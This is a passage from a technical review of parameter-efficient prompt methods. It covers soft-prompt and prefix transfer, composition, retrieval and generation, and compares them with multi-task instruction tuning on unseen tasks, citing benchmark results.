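A soft prompt consists of vectors in one model's embedding space, so another model generally can't use it directly. Su and colleagues trained a small two-layer network, called a projector, to convert RoBERTa-large prompts into prompts for the 11-billion-parameter T5. They first trained the projector to reproduce the T5 prompt for one task, which worked for that task but left the others near chance. They then trained it to reduce T5's errors on the one task instead. With this second method, a projector trained on MNLI also worked for two related tasks, with 88.2% accuracy on SNLI and 82.7% on QNLI, but not for tasks of other types.

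A projected prompt can be a good starting point for training even if it doesn't work on its own. On a task about moral duties, the prompt from the MNLI projector scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, but reached 94.6% after further training, compared with 87.0% from an ordinary start. Other transferred starts also led to scores between 92% and 96% on this task, so the ordinary run may have gone badly.

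Moving prompts between versions of the same model family is easier. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) transfers soft prompts for 20 object-detection datasets from Qwen3-VL-8B to the newer Qwen3.5-9B without a projector. The transferred prompts worked better than written descriptions of what they had learned on 18 of the datasets, and by an average of 2.3 points across all 20, but they still lost most of their value. Both studies move a prompt for the same task, so they test whether the information in it depends on the model, not whether it helps with a new task.

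### Adding prompts together

Adding prompts as vectors, unlike joining them end to end, doesn't make the input longer. Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, define a task's prompt vector as the difference between the trained prompt and its starting values:

τ = P_trained − P_start

To combine two tasks, they add the two differences, multiply the sum by a factor λ between 0.1 and 1 chosen on validation data, and add the result to a starting prompt.

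This is useful only if τ also works from other starting points, because separately trained prompts usually have different ones. On Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-7B, exchanging the starting points changed no task's score by more than 0.4 points. On T5-base, the score for classifying questions by topic fell from 95.5 to 26.5, and the score on MRPC, the paraphrase task based on news, fell from 90.8 to 83.0. Adding τ to P′ instead of P_start gives P_trained + (P′ − P_start), so the change is harmless when the two starting points differ by much less than training moves the prompt. So even when τ works from another starting point, that doesn't prove it describes the task in some general way.

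Belanec and colleagues added together the two vectors in each of 55 task pairs on T5-base. Most pairs of two-label tasks kept much of their performance on both tasks, while more diverse pairs often kept it on only one. The researchers count a combination as successful if it retains more than half of the original score on each task. Two-label tasks can meet this threshold easily, since guessing already gets about half the answers right.

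A second experiment used the sum as a starting prompt for six new tasks with 100 training examples each. The figures are F1 scores.

| Target task | Random start | Better of two source prompts | One prompt trained on both sources | Sum of two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail (inference) | 75.6 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| SNLI (inference) | 47.6 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
| AG News (topics) | 50.4 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
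| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 27.6 | 61.3 | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| SST5 (sentiment) | 83.2 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 91.5 |

Starting from a related source prompt made a very large difference on most targets, but adding a second source contributed almost nothing. Summing prompts does have the practical advantage of needing no joint training, so a user can combine existing ones. A source prompt can also be a good starting point for a task it can't yet perform. On AG News, the best source prompt scored zero without any target examples, but with 100 examples it scored 33 points higher than a randomly initialized prompt.

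Zhang, Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Dynamic Task Vector Grouping for Efficient Multi-Task Prompt Tuning*, choose which source vectors to add and revise the selection during training. They measure similarity by the dot product of the averaged task vectors. At each step, they rank the sources by similarity to the target and add them one at a time until the average similarity among the selected sources stops rising. The prompt is then the common start plus a weighted sum of the target's vector and the selected source vectors. Revising the selection matters because the target's own vector is unreliable early in training. For RTE, the most similar source changed from QNLI to MNLI during training. In their ablation, fixing the selection at the start lowered the SuperGLUE average from 77.4 to 75.2.

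They also tested two newer models, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B. On RTE with the 1B model, prompt tuning scored 74.8, prompt tuning that started from the most similar source prompt scored 57.6, and their method scored 84.1. With the 3B model, the scores were 60.4, 63.3 and 89.2, in the same order. Plain prompt tuning scored much lower on the larger model than on the smaller one, so those baselines are probably unstable. Still, the results suggest that starting from a single source prompt can seriously hurt performance in newer models too.

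### Mixing source prompts for each input

Asai, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *ATTEMPT*, keep the source prompts frozen and mix them anew for every input. First they train one prompt on each of six large datasets: MNLI, QNLI, QQP (the Quora duplicates), SST-2 (film-review sentiment), SQuAD and ReCoRD. For a target task they add a new prompt, P_target, and a small network that computes the mixture. Given an input x, the method works as follows:

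1. Summarise the input, and each prompt, by the largest value in each embedding dimension.
2. Pass the input's summary through the small network to get a vector h.
3. Compare h with each prompt's summary p̂ⱼ to get a weight, aⱼ = exp(p̂ⱼ·h/T) / Σₖ exp(p̂ₖ·h/T), where T controls how evenly the weights spread.
4. Place the prompt P(x) = P_target + Σⱼ aⱼPⱼ in front of the input, where the sum includes the target prompt as well as the source prompts.

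The target prompt always has a weight of at least one, so the model can largely ignore unhelpful sources. Training changes only the target prompt and the small network. For T5-base, the prompt has 76,800 parameters and the network about 155,000, or about 232,000 in total. If eight target tasks share one network, the total falls to about 96,000 per task.

In ablations on BoolQ, the full method scored 77.1, compared with 76.3 with a single source prompt, 73.6 with equal weights for all sources, and 50.9 with no target prompt. The results on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, follow the same order, except that equal weights did slightly better than a single source. Mixing old prompts therefore did not replace the need to train a new one, and a single source provided most of the benefit. Asai and colleagues also initialize the target prompt by copying the MNLI prompt, or the SQuAD prompt for question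 answering, so the method includes the kind of transfer that Vu and colleagues studied.

### A shared prompt with a small correction for each task

Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Prompt Tuning Enables Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, use the same six sources but train one shared prompt for all of them. Each source task k also gets two vectors of its own, uₖ with one number per prompt position and vₖ with one per embedding dimension. The prompt for the task is

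P̂ₖ = P* ∘ (uₖvₖᵀ)

where P* is the shared matrix and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The entry in row i and column j is thus P*ᵢⱼ·uₖᵢ·vₖⱼ. If P* has the rows (2, 4) and (1, 3), u = (1, 0.5) and v = (1, −1), the task's prompt has the rows (2, −4) and (0.5, −1.5). The matrix uₖvₖᵀ has rank one, so it is cheap to store. With 100 positions and 768 dimensions, P* has 76,800 numbers and each task adds only 868.

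When they trained this directly on the six datasets, the shared part tended to overfit to the larger ones. They therefore use distillation, in which a new prompt learns to imitate existing ones. They first train a separate "teacher" prompt for each source. Then they train the shared and task-specific parts together, with the loss

L = L_task + λ(L_output + L_hidden)

L_task is the ordinary loss on the correct answers. L_output measures how far the output probabilities are from the teacher's, and L_hidden does the same for the model's internal vectors. For a new task, training starts from P* and the average of the source tasks' small vectors, and updates both.

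On SuperGLUE, a plain shared prompt averaged 69.5. Adding distillation alone raised the average to 70.6, adding task-specific vectors alone raised it to 73.0, and adding both raised it to 74.1. Training only the shared matrix on the target task lowered the average to 62.5, and training only the task-specific vectors lowered it to 71.3. Increasing the number of source tasks from six to twelve added only 0.4 points on four question-answering datasets and 0.1 on four other tasks.

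The prompt was trained only on tasks that involve classifying or understanding text, but it also helped a larger T5 turn facts into sentences. With this prompt, the model scored 32.1 BLEU on E2E and 52.3 on WebNLG, compared with 29.1 and 46.0 with ordinary prompt tuning.

### How the two methods compare with full fine-tuning

The averages below are for T5-base. The SuperGLUE average covers five of its tasks, and the question-answering average covers four datasets from the MRQA collection. The LoRA figures and the SuperGLUE figures for multi-task fine-tuning come from the comparison that Zhang and colleagues compiled.

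| Method | Trained per task | GLUE | SuperGLUE | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 220 million | 84.9 | 73.9 | 74.7 |
| LoRA | 3.8 million | 85.3 | 76.5 | not listed |
| Prompt tuning | 76,800 | 72.2 | 57.8 | 69.4 |
| ATTEMPT | 232,000 | 83.4 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| ATTEMPT, targets trained jointly | 96,000 on GLUE | 85.8 | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| Multitask prompt tuning | 77,600 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 72.2 |
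| Multitask prompt tuning, targets trained jointly | 10,500 on GLUE | 85.8 | 76.1 | not listed |
| Multi-task fine-tuning on the targets | 28 million on GLUE | 83.8 | 76.1 | not listed |

Both prompt methods match full fine-tuning on GLUE and SuperGLUE while training only a tiny fraction as many parameters. They fall short of it on question answering, where each target task has more than 70,000 examples and transfer from source tasks is less useful. Neither beats LoRA on SuperGLUE, even though LoRA used no source tasks.

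Multitask prompt tuning's lead over full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE depends on one task, WSC, whose results are doubtful. Multitask prompt tuning scored 67.3 on WSC in every run, whether it had 4 training examples or all 554. LoRA and adapters also scored 67.3. These models probably give every question the same answer, which is enough to beat full fine-tuning's 59.6. Without WSC, full fine-tuning averages 77.5 and multitask prompt tuning 75.8.

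The gains over ordinary prompt tuning are also inflated, because the baseline of 57.8 is weak. When Zhang and colleagues ran prompt tuning on the same five tasks, they averaged 72.1. Starting from the most similar source prompt raised the average only to 72.6 and lowered the scores on WSC and CB. Asai and colleagues say they switched to the original version of T5 because prompts were hard to tune on the version that Vu and colleagues used.

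The switch creates another problem. Vu and colleagues point out that the original T5 was trained on labelled tasks as well as plain text, so the frozen model may already have learned some of the target tasks. The results for STS-B, a task of rating how similar two sentences are, strongly suggest that it had. Ordinary prompt tuning scored 88.8 with four examples and 89.5 with all 7,000. It's hard to see how a randomly initialized prompt could learn a rating scale from four examples unless the model had already learned it.

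To test multi-task fine-tuning with little data, Asai and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on GLUE and then on 4, 16 or 32 examples of BoolQ, CB or SciTail. Averaged over the nine combinations of task and training-set size, this model scored 69.1, compared with 74.8 for ATTEMPT and 75.8 for multitask prompt tuning. But always answering "yes" on BoolQ scores about 62%, which only the prompt methods clearly beat, and only with 32 examples. CB and SciTail are inference tasks, like MNLI in GLUE, so the advantage applies to target tasks close to a source task.

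### Interference inside a shared prompt

Several of these experiments also show source tasks interfering with each other. When Vu and colleagues trained a prompt on a mixture of all their datasets, it was a worse starting point than a prompt trained on MNLI alone, and they suspect interference. MNLI also gets a much smaller share of the training steps in a large mixture, so too little training on the useful tasks could explain some of the difference.

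Training prompts separately avoids conflicts during source training, but the conflicts can return when a method combines the prompts. In ATTEMPT, adding the SQuAD and ReCoRD prompts to the mixture raised the score on BoolQ, which is also a question-answering task, but lowered it on RTE, which isn't. Zhang and colleagues trained a single prompt on a mixture of source tasks for RTE, adding one task at a time. The score rose and fell as the mixture grew, even though MNLI, QNLI and QQP all help RTE individually, and the best result came from a subset of the sources.

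*CrossPT* (Pouramini and Faili, 2025) tested prompt sharing more systematically, on T5-base with 32 examples per task. Using a single prompt of ten vectors for all eight GLUE tasks gave the worst average and the most variable results. Adding a second shared prompt, with learned weights for each task, sharply improved the average. One prompt mainly served the inference tasks and the other the paraphrase tasks. About three shared prompts worked best. Giving each task a small private prompt also helped, and made the number of shared prompts matter less.

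These results fit the idea that too few trained parameters cause interference, but other explanations are possible. When Pouramini and Faili removed the task's name from the input, the single shared prompt did much worse, while methods with several prompts were affected less. Part of the problem is thus that one fixed prompt can't indicate which task to do, which is similar to the difficulty of prompting for a mixture of tasks. Scores also fell when unrelated tasks all used 0 and 1 as answers instead of meaningful words, although the number of trained parameters stayed the same. In multitask prompt tuning, 868 extra parameters per source task raised the average by 3.5 points, so the lack of task-specific parameters may limit a shared prompt more than its total size does.

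With such a part in place, training on several targets at once does little harm and often helps. Joint training raised ATTEMPT's GLUE average from 83.4 to 85.8 and multitask prompt tuning's from 85.6 to 85.8. When all the weights were shared, joint training lowered the average from 84.9 to 83.8, mostly because the CoLA score fell from 61.8 to 54.9.

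## Can a stored or generated prompt handle a new task without training on it?

Every method in the previous section ends with training on the target task. Without that step, a user has to reuse an existing prompt, merge several, or have a network generate a new one.

### Retrieving a stored prompt

Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model*, choose a soft prompt from a library. Their method, RoSPr (retrieval of soft prompt), uses a frozen T0-3B, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion weights. It works as follows:

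1. Take 29 of the datasets that T0's developers trained it on, together with their written templates. Most datasets have several templates. One might ask whether a film review is good or bad, another whether it is positive or negative. There are 230 templates in total.
2. Train a separate soft prompt of 100 vectors for each template, on up to 5,000 examples.
3. Store 100 training inputs for each soft prompt. A small encoder turns each input into one vector, so the library holds 23,000 vectors, each linked to a soft prompt.
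4. Draw 32 inputs from the new task, without their answers, encode them, and find the ten most similar stored inputs for each.
5. Count how often each soft prompt appears among these 320 matches, and place the most frequent one before every input of the new task.

Ye and colleagues also tried two refinements. One averages the three most frequent prompts, weighted by their counts. The other penalises prompts that bias the model towards particular answers. It runs the model with the instruction but no input, when all answers should be equally likely, and divides each prompt's count by the standard deviation of the answer probabilities.

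| Model | Average accuracy on 11 held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| T0-3B | 51.22 |
| T0-3B with the retrieved prompt | 53.24 |
| T0-3B with both refinements | 53.40 |
| T0-3B with the best stored prompt, chosen by test score | 55.60 |
| T0-11B | 60.76 |

Retrieval raised accuracy on 10 of the 11 datasets. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from three inference datasets: RTE, CB and the first part of ANLI. The best stored prompts would have added 4.4 points instead of 2.0, so retrieval achieved a little under half of the possible gain. The 4.4-point figure is probably too high, because the best of many noisy test scores is partly luck. The larger T0 still scored 7.5 points higher than RoSPr.

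The results on 14 harder tasks from BIG-bench are less consistent. Average accuracy rose from 42.6 to 45.0, but only five tasks improved, while seven got worse and two stayed the same. Accuracy rose by 18 points on a task about Hindu mythology and by 22 points on one about combining concepts. Across the other twelve tasks, average accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

Ye and colleagues report that RoSPr also beats soft prompts trained on the target tasks themselves, but those prompts had very little training. They were trained for one pass over the data, in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the rate used for the source prompts. CB has 250 training examples, so its prompt got about eight updates. In a more informative comparison, using the same search to fetch four worked examples instead of a soft prompt lowered the average to 49.45, below T0 on its own. An existing method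 for choosing among written prompts reached 52.93, almost as high as RoSPr.

All these gains are over T0, which had already learned the source tasks through multi-task fine-tuning and scores 51.22 on the held-out datasets on its own. RoSPr therefore shows that separate prompts can add a little to multi-task fine-tuning, but not how well they would work on a model without it.

### Answer format and task content

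To find out what the retrieved prompts contribute, Ye and colleagues varied the template while keeping the source dataset fixed. For each of RTE, COPA and WiC, they took the source dataset that most often supplied the best prompt and compared a prompt whose template had the same answer format as the target with one whose template had a different format. The prompt with the matching format did clearly better on all three targets.

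The type of source task mattered less. RTE and WiC both ask for "yes" or "no". Among prompts trained on yes/no templates, those from sentiment classification did better on both tasks than those from paraphrase detection, even though paraphrase detection, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, is much closer to RTE and WiC. Adding more templates per dataset helped more than adding datasets.

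The test compares only the probabilities of the listed answers, so the matching prompt must have helped by changing how the text moves the model towards "yes" or "no", not just by getting it to produce a valid answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that the prompts mainly help the model locate the task among those it can already do, much like worked examples in the context. This agrees with Genewein and colleagues' account of a prompt as evidence about the task. But T0 could already do the source tasks, so training their prompts may have added little beyond the template. Prompts trained on a model without instruction tuning might store more about the task itself.

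Other evidence suggests that a soft prompt can store more than a format. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for correct answers. It trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make the earlier model imitate the later one. On mathematics problems, the prompt for a 20-billion-weight model removed 86.8% of the difference between the two models' next-token predictions. The prompt made words such as "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely, so the model questioned its intermediate results more often. Written instructions to check its work removed at most 2.1% of the difference.

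The vectors themselves reveal little of this. Across six models, 84% to 100% of them were still closest to the word they started from after training. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) trains a second model to describe soft prompts in ordinary language. The second model's descriptions identify the kind of task, such as classification, but not which features of the text to use. The soft prompts may still contain that information, because the second model learned only from task descriptions, which also leave it out.

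### Averaging and joining prefixes

*SkillSmith* (Dery, Tjandra and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides the broadest test of merging key-value prefixes, using merging as a baseline for its own generator. For each target task, the researchers take the trained 32-position prefixes of two source tasks and merge them in several ways, on a frozen Gemma 3 4B.

Averaging takes the mean of each pair of corresponding numbers in the two prefixes. Joining places one prefix after the other, which gives 64 positions. The third method, singular value decomposition, stacks corresponding slices of the two prefixes as the columns of a matrix, finds the direction that accounts for most of both, and rescales it to a typical length. If the two slices are identical, this returns the same slice, possibly with its sign reversed, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

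Dery and colleagues tested these methods on three collections of tasks. For the first, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions (SNI), a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions, and asked it to invent a task that needs skills from both. One invented task combines counting the loops in a C++ program with judging an argument about what a pronoun refers to. Automatic filters reduced about 350,000 proposals to 21,000 tasks, with an average of 69 examples each. The second collection consists of original SNI tasks. The third is MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice exam in 29 languages, where each combination of subject and language counts as a task. For the last two collections, they used a search and Gemini to select the two source tasks.

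The table averages the losses that Dery and colleagues list for each task. Losses are per token of the correct answer, so 4.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1% and 0.92 to about 40%. None of the methods trained on the target task.

| Method | 15 composite tasks | 10 SNI tasks | 6 MMLU-ProX tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source prefix, unchanged | 4.61 | 6.90 | 1.15 |
| Average of two prefixes | 4.50 | 6.55 | 1.14 |
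| Two prefixes joined | 4.56 | 6.89 | 1.14 |
| First 32 tokens of target examples | 4.25 | 6.36 | 3.17 |
| 16 to 64 target examples in the context | 0.92 | 1.68 | 3.12 |
| SkillSmith, after training on composite tasks | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.08 |

On the composite and SNI tasks, merging barely improved on a single source prefix. The merged prefixes did slightly worse than the first 32 tokens of some target examples, which required no training. Singular value decomposition did worse than averaging on the composite tasks, with losses between 4.8 and 5.0.

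On MMLU-ProX, by contrast, a single source prefix already worked far better than examples in the context, and merging again added almost nothing. All these tasks share the same answer format, which fits the findings of Ye and colleagues, and the prefix may have conveyed only that format. The questions have up to ten options, and guessing evenly among ten gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, on the answer's letter. If the target also contains an end marker that the model predicts perfectly, the average loss over the two tokens is 1.15, the same as with the single source prefix.

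### Why joining sometimes works

Zhang and Yang's group got much better results from joining soft prompts. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model and four versions of it, each trained with reinforcement learning in one domain: mathematics, code, science or following instructions. They trained a soft prompt on each version's correct answers, then placed all four prompts before the input of the original model. The average over four benchmarks, one per domain, rose from 50.4 to 67.8. Using only the prompt for the matching domain gave 65.4, so the other prompts helped too. Reversing the order of the prompts made almost no difference.

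The joined prompts also helped on six benchmarks outside these domains, raising the average from 50.3 to 56.6. Merging the four experts into one set of weights gave 53.5 or 54.1, depending on the method. Most of the prompts' lead over the better merging method comes from tool calling and a test of when the model refuses requests. On difficult reasoning problems, the prompts raised the score from 11.1 to 25.8, but merging the weights raised it almost as much, to 25.6. Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't report how each prompt does alone on these six benchmarks, so the gain may come from one useful prompt rather than the combination.

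Their other results make this plausible. The instruction-following prompt alone raised the average over the four domain benchmarks to 60.99. The four scores rose by a total of 42 points, 24 of them on the prompt's own benchmark, so the other three rose by an average of about six points each. This is direct evidence that a single soft prompt can help with tasks it was not trained on. The original model may have had weaknesses that affected many tasks, such as a poor approach to working through problems, and any of the experts could have corrected some of them.

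The success is hard to reconcile with the result described earlier from *Cartridges at Scale*, which trained 20 cartridges of patient records separately. The model reached 73.6% accuracy with only the right cartridge, but with all 20 together it did worse than the 37.5% it reached with no records. Joint training helped the cartridges, but training each new soft prompt with the earlier ones already in place lowered the final average from 67.8 to 65.2.

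Several differences could explain this. Zhang and Yang's group joined four prompts, not twenty. In half of their training examples, they also put a random stretch of text before the prompt so that the prompt would work after other material. Without this precaution, the average was 64.5, still far above the original model's. The content probably matters too. Only one patient's record can answer a given question, so the other 19 caches are distractions, whereas a habit learned from mathematics can help with science. Removing the mathematics prompt lowered the science score by 6.5 points. But prompts can also interfere with each other, and adding the code prompt temporarily lowered the instruction-following score by about two points.

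Position encoding is another possible obstacle. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) points out that two caches built separately both start at position 0, so joining them gives the model conflicting positions. It solves this by processing the second text after the first, so that the positions continue from one to the next. Soft prompts avoid the problem because the model computes their keys from the joined input. This also lets later prompt vectors attend to earlier ones, which fixed prefixes cannot do.

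### SkillSmith: writing a new prefix

Averaging and joining ignore what the source tasks are about. SkillSmith instead uses a second copy of Gemma 3 4B, with trainable weights, to read the source prefixes together with text about the tasks. It generates a prefix in the following steps:

1. A small network converts each source prefix into a form that the second model can attend to.
2. The second model reads a description of each source task with 4 to 16 worked examples, followed by the converted prefix.
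3. It then reads text about the target task. This can include worked examples and an explanation, written by Gemini 2.5, of how the source tasks might help.
4. A row of placeholder tokens follows, and the model computes keys and values for them as it would for ordinary text.
5. SkillSmith removes the position encoding from these keys. Another small network turns the keys and values into the new prefix, which has 32 positions in the tests.

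To train SkillSmith, Dery and colleagues attach the generated prefix to the frozen Gemma and measure its loss on examples of the target task. They backpropagate this loss through the frozen model but update only SkillSmith's weights. They train SkillSmith on about 17,000 of the composite tasks, and sometimes drop the source prefixes from its input so that it doesn't rely on them too heavily.

SkillSmith generates a prefix without training on the target task, but it takes some of the target's examples, with their answers, as input. The natural comparison is therefore with putting examples directly into the frozen model's context. In-context examples did better on 11 of the 15 composite tasks. SkillSmith did better on 6 of the 10 SNI tasks and on all six MMLU-ProX tasks. It also keeps the input short by replacing up to 64 examples with 32 prefix positions.

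To test generalisation, Dery and colleagues divided the 15 composite tasks into three groups of five, according to whether both, one or neither of a task's source tasks had also contributed to training tasks. SkillSmith ranked first in every group. This is encouraging, but five tasks per group is very few, and SNI contains many similar tasks, so a source task that was not used in training can still closely resemble one that was.

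### Further training from the generated prefix

SkillSmith has its clearest advantage when training continues on the target task. On 13 of the 15 composite tasks, its prefix led to the lowest final loss of any starting point. Its final loss averaged 0.45, compared with 0.61 when training started from the text of target examples and 0.62 from an ordinary start. Starting from averaged source prefixes led to 0.67 and from joined ones to 0.70, so merging source prefixes was worse than ignoring the source tasks.

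The advantage disappeared on the SNI tasks, which have about a thousand examples each and are mostly easy for current models. On these tasks, the three best methods each won about half of their comparisons with one another. On MMLU-ProX, SkillSmith's average loss after training was 1.02, compared with 1.10 for averaged or joined prefixes. This pattern resembles the earlier soft-prompt results, where a good starting point helped most when target data were scarce.

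### How much do the source prefixes contribute?

Dery and colleagues rank methods by Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. On each task, the method with the lower loss wins, and the ratings are chosen to fit the resulting win rates. If two methods have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the expected share of tasks on which the first wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

They trained versions of SkillSmith with different inputs and compared them on composite tasks:

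| What SkillSmith reads | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1209 |
| Source prefixes only | 1455 |
| Text only | 1622 |
| Text and source prefixes | 1714 |

The text contributes more than the prefixes. Adding the prefixes to the text raises the rating by 92 points, which corresponds to winning on about 63% of tasks, or nine or ten of the 15. Chance alone would often produce that result. Prefixes without text seem to contain usable information, because their 246-point lead over no input corresponds to a win rate of about 80%.

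The choice of source tasks also had a limited effect. After further training, the average loss on the 15 composite tasks was 0.45 with the true source tasks and 0.47 with tasks found by the search. When Gemini had to choose from randomly drawn pairs, the loss was 0.50, still well below the 0.62 from ordinary training. Most of the gain doesn't depend on having the right source prefixes. It probably comes from what SkillSmith learned from 17,000 training tasks and from the text about the target. The text alone is not enough. When Dery and colleagues trained an ordinary prefix on the target with the same text added to the inputs, it generally did worse than SkillSmith's prefix.

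Elo ratings also don't reflect the size of differences. In-context examples beat SkillSmith by 0.6847 to 0.6881 on one composite task and by 0.45 to 3.03 on another (lower is better), and each counts as one win. The ratings depend on which methods are compared, and here they are based on only 15, 10 and 6 test tasks. They also reflect the probability the model gives the correct answer, not how often it answers correctly.

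The most important missing comparison is multi-task fine-tuning. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a Gemma 3 4B with its own weights trained jointly on the same 17,000 tasks. SkillSmith also uses multi-task training on all those tasks, but it updates the weights of a second Gemma, which writes a prefix instead of answering directly. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether generating a prefix transfers better than training a model to do the tasks.

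### Other networks that generate prefixes

Networks that generate prefixes existed before SkillSmith, but most compress information that the user supplies for the task at hand. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) names two earlier examples: MEND, which compresses worked examples into a prefix, and gist tokens, which compress written instructions. Neither has to combine prefixes from other tasks.

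Charakorn and colleagues mainly generate LoRA corrections from documents, but in one experiment they generate a 20-position prefix for a frozen Qwen3-4B. The network reads a long text that contains a four-digit number, and the frozen model must report the number without seeing the text. The network trained only on texts of up to 256 tokens, yet accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 8,000. Accuracy started to fall sooner, at around 4,000 tokens, when the network wrote finished keys directly instead of having the frozen model apply its own normalisation and position encoding to the generated keys. The experiment tests whether a generated prefix can hold a new fact, which is easier than making the model perform a new task.

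For new tasks, researchers have more often generated LoRA corrections than soft prompts or prefixes. *vSFT* (2026) describes a series of networks from 2025 and 2026 that turn a task description or document into a LoRA correction without further training, with later versions for code repositories and the skills of AI agents. In *Program-as-Weights*, generated LoRA corrections did better than generated prefixes of the same size.

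## How well does multi-task fine-tuning carry over to unseen tasks?

The SkillSmith experiments lack a baseline in which one model learns many tasks in its own weights. Other researchers have tested such models on unseen tasks since 2021, usually with written instructions. Instruction tuning often brought large gains, but the gains depend on how much the new tasks resemble the training tasks.

### Holding out whole groups of tasks

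An unseen dataset can still test a familiar task. MNLI and RTE both test inference, for example, so a model trained on MNLI has already learned much of what RTE requires. For this reason, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type, such as translation, sentiment and inference. To test a cluster, they trained a model on all the others except closely related ones, so the model they tested on inference had no training on paraphrase detection. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. The tuned model, FLAN, started from LaMDA-PT, which has 137 billion parameters.

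The table compares FLAN with the untuned model, which could not handle natural instructions and so received prompts written for GPT-3. Scores are percent accuracy, except for translation, which uses BLEU.

| Held-out dataset | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, 5 or 10 examples in the context | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
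| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| ANLI, part 1 (inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first three datasets, instruction tuning worked almost exactly as well as giving the untuned model a few worked examples. The untuned model could evidently already translate, recall facts and judge sentiment, but the prompt alone did not get it to do so. On StoryCloze and ANLI, FLAN did clearly better than the untuned model with examples, so the training added something the examples did not.

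Instruction tuning did little for tasks that amount to continuing a text. On seven commonsense and pronoun tasks of this kind, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. Wei and colleagues report that FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, but that count uses the template that did best on labelled examples from each dataset, so the comparison is not strictly zero-shot.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) held out four types of task at once: inference, pronoun resolution, sentence completion and word senses. Their model, T0, started from the 11-billion-weight T5 with the extra training on ordinary text that Lester and colleagues had introduced. T0 beat the untuned T5 on all 11 held-out datasets, and matched or beat GPT-3, which is 16 times as large, on nine. These scores are medians over all the prompts written for a dataset,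 so they don't depend on picking a good one. But the split is less strict than FLAN's, because T0 trained on paraphrase detection before being tested on inference.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these early collections, and SkillSmith's developers later drew on it. It contains 1,616 tasks, with 12 categories held out for testing. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter T5, called Tk-Instruct, on 757 English tasks, after removing any that came from the same dataset as a test task. Each input included a written definition of the task and two worked examples, so the test is not zero-shot in the sense used here.

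On 119 unseen English tasks, Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L, compared with 30.2 for the untuned T5. A T5 trained on 1,000 examples of each test task reached 74.3, so training on other tasks closed about 72% of the gap. But the untuned T5 was a very low starting point, since copying the answer from one of the worked examples scored almost as well, at 28.5.

### More tasks, larger models and different wording

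All three groups found that more training tasks help. Wei and colleagues added seven task clusters to the training set one at a time and tested on three others. The average score rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at the end. For Tk-Instruct, each doubling of the number of training tasks added roughly the same number of points, but using more than 64 examples per task did not help further.

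The effect of model size is less clear. FLAN's training helped models with 68 and 137 billion weights, but models with 8 billion or fewer got worse on held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. But small models don't always get worse. T0's training helped a model with 3 billion weights, and a version of Tk-Instruct with 770 million scored 48.0, far above the untuned 11-billion-weight T5. Webson and colleagues point to two other differences from FLAN, namely that T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text and that their own prompts were more varied.

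The evidence on whether varied prompts help is also mixed. T0 improved substantially on held-out tasks even with one prompt per training dataset. Raising the number to an average of 5.7 increased the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and reduced the variation in scores between prompt wordings on 7. Increasing the number of templates per dataset from one to ten made almost no difference for FLAN.

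Wording matters more at test time. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, T0's median accuracy was 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them. T0 also scored only 32.3 on the unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, two points above the untuned T5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's long task definitions looked too different from T0's training prompts. A model can generalise to new tasks but still fail when someone describes them in an unfamiliar style. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for language models that take graphs as input. Training on several kinds of rewritten instructions helped with those kinds, but did little for two others and sometimes made results worse.

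### A thousand tasks

In *ZeroPrompt*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) used even more tasks. They trained Chinese T5 models on public datasets and up to 800 tasks from their company's systems for analysing sales conversations. One task is to judge whether a salesperson told the customer about a discount. The table shows results on unseen tasks.

| Weights in the model | 100 tasks, 128 examples per class | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples per class | 800 tasks, 128 examples per class |
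|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
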